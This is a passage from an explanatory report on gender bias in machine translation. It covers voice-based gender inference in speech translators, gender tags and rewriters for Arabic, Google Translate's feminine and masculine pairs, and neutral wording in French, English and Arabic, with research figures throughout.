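The second step matters because verbs in the *ne* construction that Savi and colleagues studied don't change with the speaker's gender, so a program that made every verb feminine for a female speaker would introduce errors.

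According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for female speakers was as high as 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. Nobody appears to have published a paper on HGAST, so outsiders can't check how the team obtained these figures. Rediff's summary of the results omits the accuracy before correction and any figures for men or for Gujarati.

Without a baseline, we can't tell how much HGAST improved the translations. Suppose 100 women each say one sentence, and only 30 of the translations need a gendered verb. A translator that always uses the masculine form would score 70% if the test counts all 100 sentences, but 0% if it counts only those 30.

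The figures for men matter just as much, because a program that used feminine verbs for everybody would score 100% for women and 0% for men. HGAST's voice detection should prevent this, but only a test with both men and women would show how often it mistakes one for the other. The detection would also look more reliable on recordings of clear adult voices than on recordings of children or of people on a noisy street.

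### What models take from the voice

HGAST detects gender in a separate step, but a direct translator has no such step, and its developers may not know whether it uses the speaker's voice to determine gender. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) examined three models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The oldest, from 2020, learned speech translation from TED talks alone. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the text model can use.

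For each model, Fucci and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the speaker's gender from the model's internal values. If the probe succeeds, those values contain information about the speaker's gender. The table gives averages over the three languages. Probe scores are F1, and guessing would score about 50. COMET measures overall translation quality.

| Model | Probe score | Correct for women | Correct for men | COMET |
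|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older direct model | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

The older model translates worst overall but is by far the best at matching women's gender. In the two newer models, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, the adapter removes much of the information about the speaker's gender. Before the adapter, the probe scored 89.6 on ZeroSwot and 68.5 on SeamlessM4T. The loss may occur because an adapter has to make speech resemble text, which contains no voice.

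Across models and languages, the probe score predicted gender accuracy almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). This result is based on only nine data points from three models, and a correlation can't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. But the result is consistent with the reasoning behind Bansal and colleagues' extra loss term, which rewards an encoder for keeping the speaker's gender.

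Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested models' use of the speaker's voice more directly in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. They studied the same older model and a group of less accurate ones, all trained only on TED talks, so they could also compare the output with the training text.

In the training text, the masculine forms of the words studied were about twice as common as the feminine forms. But the older model did not always write a word's more common form. Of the 197 feminine words it produced in Spanish, 173 have a masculine form that is more common in that text.

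Conti and colleagues then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the model had to predict words without sound. It gave the masculine form an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language, which is higher than the share of masculine forms in the training text. When they restored the sound, the model often switched to the feminine form for a woman's voice. For *diventata*, it gave the masculine form a probability of 85% without sound and the feminine form 99% with the recording.

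To find out which sounds affect the choice of gender, the researchers hid small parts of the spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. They ranked the parts by how much hiding them changed the probability of one gender over the other. Hiding the top-ranked parts, up to a fifth of the total, reversed the older model's choice of gender in 37% to 47% of cases. The findings about voice and pronouns come from these reversed cases.

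Earlier researchers had assumed that models rely on pitch, since women's voices are usually higher. Conti and colleagues found that the most important frequencies were above the pitch range, at about 350 to 2,500 hertz. These contain the first two formants, resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish vowels and are also usually higher in women's voices. Changing only a speaker's pitch would therefore probably not hide their gender from the model. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every reversal also involved hiding some of the pitch range.

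The most important word was "I" in 36% to 46% of the reversed cases, and "I" or a related word such as "I'm", "my" or "me" in 43% to 54%. "I" has no gender in written English, but when somebody says it aloud, the model can use the sound of the voice much as a text translator uses "she" or "he". For the less accurate models, these first-person words were the most important in only 15% to 20% of reversed cases.

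Hiding sound reversed 52% to 67% of the older model's feminine choices but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. Manna and colleagues found the same imbalance when they switched off attention heads in text models.

The older model is far from the current state of the art, and the test had only 355 to 440 gendered words per language. Conti and colleagues did not study language models that accept speech, which may work differently.

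### When the voice is a poor guide

A model that infers gender from the voice can be accurate on average and still misgender some people. Fucci and colleagues name transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. They cite studies of women with Reinke's oedema, a swelling of the vocal cords that deepens the voice. Conti and colleagues also object in principle, because inferring gender from the voice treats gender as a biological fact when it is also social and a matter of identity. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) had already argued that relying only on vocal features could be unsuitable for some users.

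Inferring gender from the speaker's voice may do the most harm to people for whom the masculine default was right. A translator that always uses the masculine correctly gives a boy, or a transgender man with a high voice, *sono stanco* ("I am tired"). If it starts inferring gender from the voice, it may give him the feminine *sono stanca*. MuST-SHE labels gender by the pronouns speakers use for themselves, but it can't show how often this error happens because it has no separate results for people whose voices are likely to mislead a model. It also has no non-binary forms.

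However, removing the voice would be a bad solution for most women. In Spanish, Bansal and colleagues' original translator got 90% of women's gendered words wrong, compared with 13% for the version that uses the voice. Fucci and colleagues note that developers often try to make a system fairer by removing information about gender, but here the models with less of that information served women worse.

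Users can avoid the problem by stating their gender, provided the translator follows that setting when it conflicts with the voice. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues tested this for English to Italian in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (2023). They compared two models, one for each gender, with a single model that takes a gender tag. They built one version of the single model by further training an existing translator with tags, and another by training with tags from the start. The table shows how often the output matched the gender tag.

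| Voice and tag | Two separate models | Tags added later | Tags from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's voice, feminine tag | 73.3% | 66.8% | 84.0% |
| Man's voice, masculine tag | 92.5% | 78.0% | 92.7% |
| Woman's voice, masculine tag | 80.9% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| Man's voice, feminine tag | 56.1% | 47.1% | 69.0% |

The model trained with tags from the start performed best in every comparison. A finished translator has already learned to rely on the voice, and adding tags later does not fully undo this. Even the best model used feminine forms for only 69% of the words when a man's voice came with a feminine tag, compared with 84% for a woman's voice. It would therefore use the wrong gender in almost a third of these words for a transgender woman whose voice resembles a man's, even if she had stated her gender.

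Gaido and colleagues tried two ways to make the model ignore the voice. They trained the encoder to hide the speaker's gender from a classifier, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues did. They also altered the pitch and formants in part of the training recordings, so that many no longer matched their gender tags. Neither method made the best model more accurate with a feminine tag. With less information from the voice, the models tended to default to masculine forms instead of following the tag more closely.

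Bansal and colleagues also added their modes to a finished translator, but probably with better results. They don't report the conflicting cases separately, but if men spoke half the Italian words in the test, the feminine mode's average of 87.5% means it was right for at least 75% of the men's words, even if it made no errors for women. One likely reason is that they trained it on many recordings of men paired with feminine translations, so the voice was no longer a reliable clue.

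A program that corrects the finished text can avoid the conflict because it doesn't need the recording. HGAST appears to need the voice only for its first step. If its developers let users state their gender instead, the remaining steps could work the same way, and a user's voice would no longer affect the correction.

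## Letting users choose a gender, see both versions or get neutral wording

A program that corrects text still has to get the gender from somewhere. Its developers can ask the user, show a masculine and a feminine version, or try to make the translation gender-neutral.

### Setting the speaker's and the listener's gender

*The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* describes a web page that runs the 2022 rewriter. The user types a sentence in English or Arabic and uses buttons to set the speaker's gender and the listener's gender. If the sentence is in English, the page sends it to Google Translate and then rewrites the Arabic translation.

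For each person, the user can select masculine, feminine, both or neither. A woman writing to somebody she has never met could select feminine for herself and both for the listener, and the page would show two versions. Selecting everything gives four. For "I am a doctor and you are a nurse", they should be:

| Target | Arabic | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/2M | أنا طبيب وأنت ممرض | *ana tabib wa-anta mumarrid* |
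| 1F/2M | أنا طبيبة وأنت ممرض | *ana tabiba wa-anta mumarrid* |
| 1M/2F | أنا طبيب وأنت ممرضة | *ana tabib wa-anti mumarrida* |
| 1F/2F | أنا طبيبة وأنت ممرضة | *ana tabiba wa-anti mumarrida* |

The page also shows the Arabic from before the rewrite and colours the gendered words, blue for the speaker and orange for the listener, so that someone who reads Arabic can check just those words. If the user selects no gender, the page rewrites nothing, so a woman still gets Google's masculine default.

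Users who ask for more versions also see more errors. At the rewriter's error rate of 5.5%, a user who always asked for all four would see about one wrong version every four or five sentences.

The tool's makers also suggest using it outside translation, on websites that address every reader as the same gender. They cite a baba ghanoush recipe on an Arabic cooking website that addresses the reader as a woman, and an article on job hunting in the Arabic edition of *Harvard Business Review* that addresses the reader as a man. Such websites could let readers set their own gender with one click, much as they now choose a language, and the setting would apply to every page.

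### Google's move from detecting to rewriting

Google Translate shows both feminine and masculine translations instead of asking the user to choose a gender. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced the feature for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for whole sentences from Turkish into English. Google Translate began translating the Turkish *o bir doktor* as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

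For single words, Google only had to add genders to its dictionary. Sentences took three steps, which Johnson (2018), a Google engineer, explained in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*:

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish leaves the gender open. Looking for the neutral pronoun *o* isn't enough, because Turkish often omits it. *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?"
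2. If the gender is open, the system requests a feminine translation, a masculine one and one with no gender specified. A gender tag at the start of the sentence tells the translation model which to produce.
3. A final check compares the results. Users see the pair only if each translation has the right gender and the two are otherwise identical.

The translation model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the final check rejected pairs that differed in anything besides gender. If one translation had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default. Google showed a pair for only about 60% of the queries that should have had one. Johnson estimated that 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, so a pair would have appeared for about 6% of all Turkish queries.

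By 2020 Google had added support for English-to-Spanish sentences, but the method was hard to extend to more languages. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, attributed this to separate translations that often differed in wording as well as gender. Each new source language also needed its own classifier, which took a lot of labelled data to train.

The new method starts with a single translation. If the source is gender-neutral but the English translation is gendered, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender, and a final step checks that nothing else has changed. Because the second version is an edited copy of the first, the two are much less likely to differ in unrelated wording, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other.

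To train the rewriting model, Google used a program to swap the pronouns in a large amount of English text. The correct swap depends on the sentence, because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". So the program produced every possible swap, and a language model chose the most natural one. The trained model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Johnson measured the improvement as bias reduction, where bias means choosing a gender that the source doesn't specify. If the old system did this for 90% of sentences and the new one for 45%, the reduction is 50%. For Turkish, the 2018 method reduced bias by 60% compared with the original Google Translate, and rewriting reduced it by 95% from the same baseline. The reduction was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time as rewriting.

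Precision averaged 97%, which means that about 3 in every 100 pairs should not have appeared.

### Where Google offers pairs now

Together, the 2018 and 2020 announcements cover single words from English into four languages, and sentences from English into Spanish and from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. On its help page, as of June 2026, Google says that pairs are available for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but it does not list the languages.

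None of these pages mentions Arabic. Google Translate didn't offer Arabic pairs in 2021, and Google doesn't appear to have announced them since, so Arabic coverage remains unconfirmed.

The 2020 method would not transfer easily to Arabic. All four of its source languages have neutral pronouns, and English shows gender mostly in "he", "she" and related words, so the rewriting model has little to change. A model for Arabic would also have to change nouns, adjectives and verbs, and detect when the English source already gives the gender.

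A newer feature might let Arabic users get around this. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced that Google Translate would offer alternative translations in the United States and India, with an "ask" button for follow-up questions. It mentions idioms and tone but not gender. Before the release, PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* reported that users would be able to choose whether they were speaking to a man or a woman. But Android Authority's *Google Translate wants to give you more control with alternative translations* (2026), which looked at the unreleased feature in the app, mentions only differences in meaning and formality. A user could perhaps ask for a feminine version, but only if she knew she needed one.

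### Changing only the people whose gender is open

A sentence can mention one person whose gender the source states and another whose gender it leaves open. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *GATE X-E*, built a test for this from human translations of Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian sentences into English, with between 1,250 and 1,850 sentences for each language. One Turkish example is *Babası vasiyetinde arabayı ona bıraktı*:

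- Feminine: "Her father left her the car in his will."
- Masculine: "His father left him the car in his will."
- Neutral: "Their father left them the car in his will."

The Turkish word *baba* means "father", so "his will" has to stay the same in all three versions. A program that swapped every pronoun in the masculine version would write "Her father left her the car in her will", which makes the will hers instead of her father's.

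The program can't always determine from the English alone which genders can be changed. "He asked his sister if she would visit" could be a translation of a Turkish sentence with *kardeş* (brother or sister) or *kız kardeş* (sister). With *kardeş*, each person can be masculine, feminine or neutral in English, so there are nine correct versions. With *kız kardeş*, "sister" and "she" must stay, so only the other person's gender can vary, which leaves three.

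In this test, as in the Arabic corpus, a personal name does not determine the person's gender. Beyza is normally a woman's name in Turkish, but "Beyza couldn't finish his dinner" is still an accepted version.

Rarrick and colleagues had GPT-4 write a feminine, a masculine and a neutral version of each translation. The prompt split the task into steps and included three worked examples. The table shows how often the result exactly matched the human version. The first two columns cover changes from masculine to feminine, and the last covers sentences whose source states everyone's gender, so the translation should not change.

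| Source language | Only pronouns involved | Gendered nouns involved | Nothing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96% | 60% | 87% |
| Finnish | 97% | 54% | 89% |
| Hungarian | 96% | 68% | 84% |
| Persian | 99% | 68% | 54% |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when it had only pronouns to change. Pronouns in these source languages never show gender, so a program can safely change every gendered pronoun in the translation. Nouns like "sister" are harder because the program has to check each one against the source and work out which pronouns go with it.

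Some mismatches are harmless, such as GPT-4 writing "Ms. Müller" where the human version had "Mrs. Müller". But an annotator who reviewed the Turkish mismatches found that most of those in sentences with gendered nouns were real omissions. Of the 427 mismatches in the masculine and feminine versions of these sentences, 55.5% involved a noun and 37.5% a pronoun that GPT-4 should have changed. Unnecessary changes were rare. In the Turkish sentences with nothing to change, all 57 errors in the masculine and feminine versions were pronouns that GPT-4 should have left alone.

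### Two people need four versions

A masculine and a feminine translation are enough for "I am a doctor", but not for "I am a doctor and you are a nurse". A woman doctor speaking to a male nurse can't use an all-masculine or an all-feminine version.

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, makes the same point about "The secretary was angry with the boss". With two possible genders for each person, a sentence with *n* people whose gender is unspecified needs 2ⁿ versions: four for the secretary and the boss, eight for three people and 32 for five. Adding a neutral option raises the number to 3ⁿ, or 243 for five people.

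Nobody wants to read 32 translations. Garg and colleagues therefore trained models to write one Spanish sentence that contains both forms wherever they differ:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

The model also has to link each pair of gendered forms to a person in the English text. *Enojado* and *enojada* ("angry") describe the secretary, so the form used must match *el secretario* or *la secretaria*. Without the link, a user could get *el secretario estaba enojada*, which combines a masculine noun with a feminine adjective.

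To teach the model these links, Garg and colleagues added a term to its training loss:

L = L_translation − (λ / k) × Σ log P(m_i, a_i)

In this term, k is the number of pairs in the sentence, a_i is the English word that pair i belongs to, and m_i is the point between the pair's two forms. P(m_i, a_i) is the share of one attention head's attention that goes to that English word when the model reaches that point, and λ is the term's weight. The term is smallest when the head gives nearly all its attention to the right word, such as "secretary" when the model generates *enojado / enojada*. When the model is in use, the program links each pair to the English word that gets the most attention.

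An app could then show a single sentence with one switch for each person. The user would make two choices for the secretary and the boss instead of comparing four sentences, or five choices for five people instead of comparing 32. The Arabic web page already has separate controls for the speaker and the listener, and it would need similar switches if its makers added other people mentioned in a sentence. Garg and colleagues tested translation from English into six European languages, not Arabic, and offered only masculine and feminine forms.

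### Neutral wording in French

Users don't need gender switches if a translation's wording doesn't indicate anyone's gender. In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a program that replaces masculine generics in French with collective nouns, which name a group as a whole. For example, *les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes *le lectorat assidu finance le journal* ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). Collective nouns still have a grammatical gender, such as masculine for *lectorat* and feminine for *police*, but it doesn't depend on who is in the group.

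The program looks up the noun in a dictionary of 315 entries and adjusts the words that agree with it. In the newspaper sentence, the article, the adjective and the verb all change from plural to singular. Doyen and Todirascu also gave the task to Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, with and without nouns from the dictionary. They compared the results with 500 sentences they had rewritten by hand. Word error rate is the number of word changes needed, per 100 words, to turn the output into the handwritten version.

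| Method | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 12.53 | 81.8 |
| Rules and dictionary | 3.92 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus with the dictionary | 4.45 | 93.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus without the dictionary | 12.29 | 82.8 |

(The published average for the rules is 3.81, but the results for the two halves of the test imply 3.92.)

Without the dictionary, Claude 3 Opus scored about the same as leaving the text unchanged. It often chose a collective noun that didn't fit or doesn't exist. In a sentence about a Swedish king who owed money to the merchants of Lübeck, it replaced *aux marchands* ("to the merchants") with *au négoce* ("to the trade"). The scores may slightly understate performance, since a different but acceptable noun also counts as an error.

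The method has a narrow range. More than half of the dictionary (164 entries) consists of words for the speakers of a language, such as *anglophonie*, and many of the other nouns are uncommon in everyday French. A collective noun also can't refer to one person, so the method can't make "I am a doctor" neutral. Doyen and Todirascu chose collective nouns partly because French speakers object to them less than to spellings like *professeur·e*, which combine the masculine and feminine forms. But they cite two 2023 studies suggesting that neutral wording does less than those spellings to counter readers' assumption that the people are men.

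Translation models seldom use the combined spellings either. *FairTranslate* (2025) reports that models rarely produced forms like *un.e* or the neutral pronoun *iel* on a test set of 806 sentences whose correct translations into French contain them. Prompts that explained the linguistic or moral reasons for using these forms helped, but not enough.

### "One" and "they" in English

English has an easier solution in "they", but in *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami trained mBART to use "one" when the gender was unknown, to avoid confusion with the plural "they". Training on examples in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian raised mBART's share of neutral pronouns from 0.72% to 93.37% in the test sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice.

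The sentences are unusual. In one, *O daha hızlı koşuyor* ("he or she runs faster") follows the Turkish for "Sally and Adam are rivals". Other systems wrote "He runs faster", and the trained model wrote "One runs faster". The reader knows Sally's and Adam's genders but can't tell which of them is faster. The 93.37% therefore doesn't show how well the model would translate *o bir doktor* ("he or she is a doctor"), where "one is a doctor" would be an odd way to describe someone.

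The 2.5% figure for GPT-4 also seems to count only "one". Over the whole collection, GPT-4 used "they" in another 13% of such sentences, and Zahraei and Emami took that "they" to mean both people.

GPT-4 can write neutral English when asked. In the *GATE X-E* test, its versions with "they" matched the human ones in 98% to 99% of the sentences that had only pronouns of one gender to change. So its low score in *Translate With Care* probably reflects its default behavior more than its ability.

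The extra training also made mBART slightly worse at ordinary translation. On a general test set, its COMET scores fell by 0.14 to 0.21 in all six languages, and most of the scores were between −0.6 and 0.3. A developer could avoid this loss by leaving the translation model unchanged and rewriting its output, as Google does.

### Why Arabic has no simple "they"

"They" works as a neutral pronoun in English because speakers already use it for one person and the words around it don't show gender, so "They are tired" fits anybody. Arabic has two plural words for "they", the masculine *hum* and the feminine *hunna*, and "tired" has to agree with whichever one the translator picks.

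Arabic's dual pronouns, *huma* ("they two") and *antuma* ("you two"), are the same for men and women. Some people use them for one person, much like the singular "they". An opinion piece in The Hoya, a Georgetown University student newspaper, describes them as the most popular gender-neutral workaround in Arabic.

*Gender and the Arabic Language*, an article in the journal *Kohl*, raises several objections to using the dual pronoun *huma* for one person. The pronoun is neutral, but the words that agree with it are not, so "they are tired" is still either *huma mut'aban* (masculine) or *huma mut'abatan* (feminine). Using the dual for one person is also ungrammatical and sounds wrong to most native speakers. The article cites a non-binary person who finds a form that means "two" the opposite of what they want. It also objects to writing the masculine and feminine side by side, which it calls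 tiresome for writers, translators and readers.

A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a gender by rephrasing. First-person verbs don't show gender in Arabic, so "I am a doctor" could become *a'mal fi al-tibb*, "I work in medicine", and "I'm tired" could become *ta'ibtu*, "I've got tired". The first rewording is less precise than the original, since a nurse also works in medicine. Rephrasing is harder when the sentence describes the listener, because many second-person verbs have a masculine and a feminine form. Arabic also has collective nouns like *al-shurta* ("the police"), so a version of the French program might work for groups. None of the Arabic rewriters described earlier attempts either kind of rewording.

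The Arabic web page has no neutral option. Its makers acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people, and say they knew of no published sociolinguistic research on alternatives for Arabic. Google said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender, but its help page still describes only feminine and masculine translations. Choosing between the two forms is still better for non-binary Arabic speakers than always getting the masculine, since some will prefer one of them, but it doesn't give them a form of their own.

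### Effort and misuse

A pair of translations labelled feminine and masculine is probably the most convenient option for a woman translating one sentence. She doesn't have to know that Arabic or Spanish will need her gender, and she can use the label to pick the right version even if she can't read the language. With a 20-sentence biography, she might have to choose 20 times, so setting her gender once is better. A setting is also the only practical option for live speech, where nobody can stop to compare two versions of every remark.

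The setting for the listener's gender has to be easy to change because the listener may be a different person in the next line. It also works only if the user knows that gender. Someone writing to a stranger called Noor, a name that both men and women have, can only guess, and can be as wrong as the program. Gender-neutral wording would be worth some loss of precision here.

Any tool that lets users choose a gender can also be used to misgender people. The makers of the Arabic page warn that someone could do this deliberately. For example, a user could take a message addressed to a transgender woman and have the page change every word that refers to her to the masculine. Anyone who writes Arabic can already do this by hand, so the tool adds little for a single message, but a program could do it to thousands of messages or to every page of a website.

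Removing the choice would not prevent this kind of abuse and would bring back the masculine default for everyone else. A messaging app could reduce the risk by letting each person set the gender for words about themselves. The sender would then control the 1M or 1F words and the recipient the 2M or 2F words, so the sender could not change the gender used for the recipient in the text the recipient reads.
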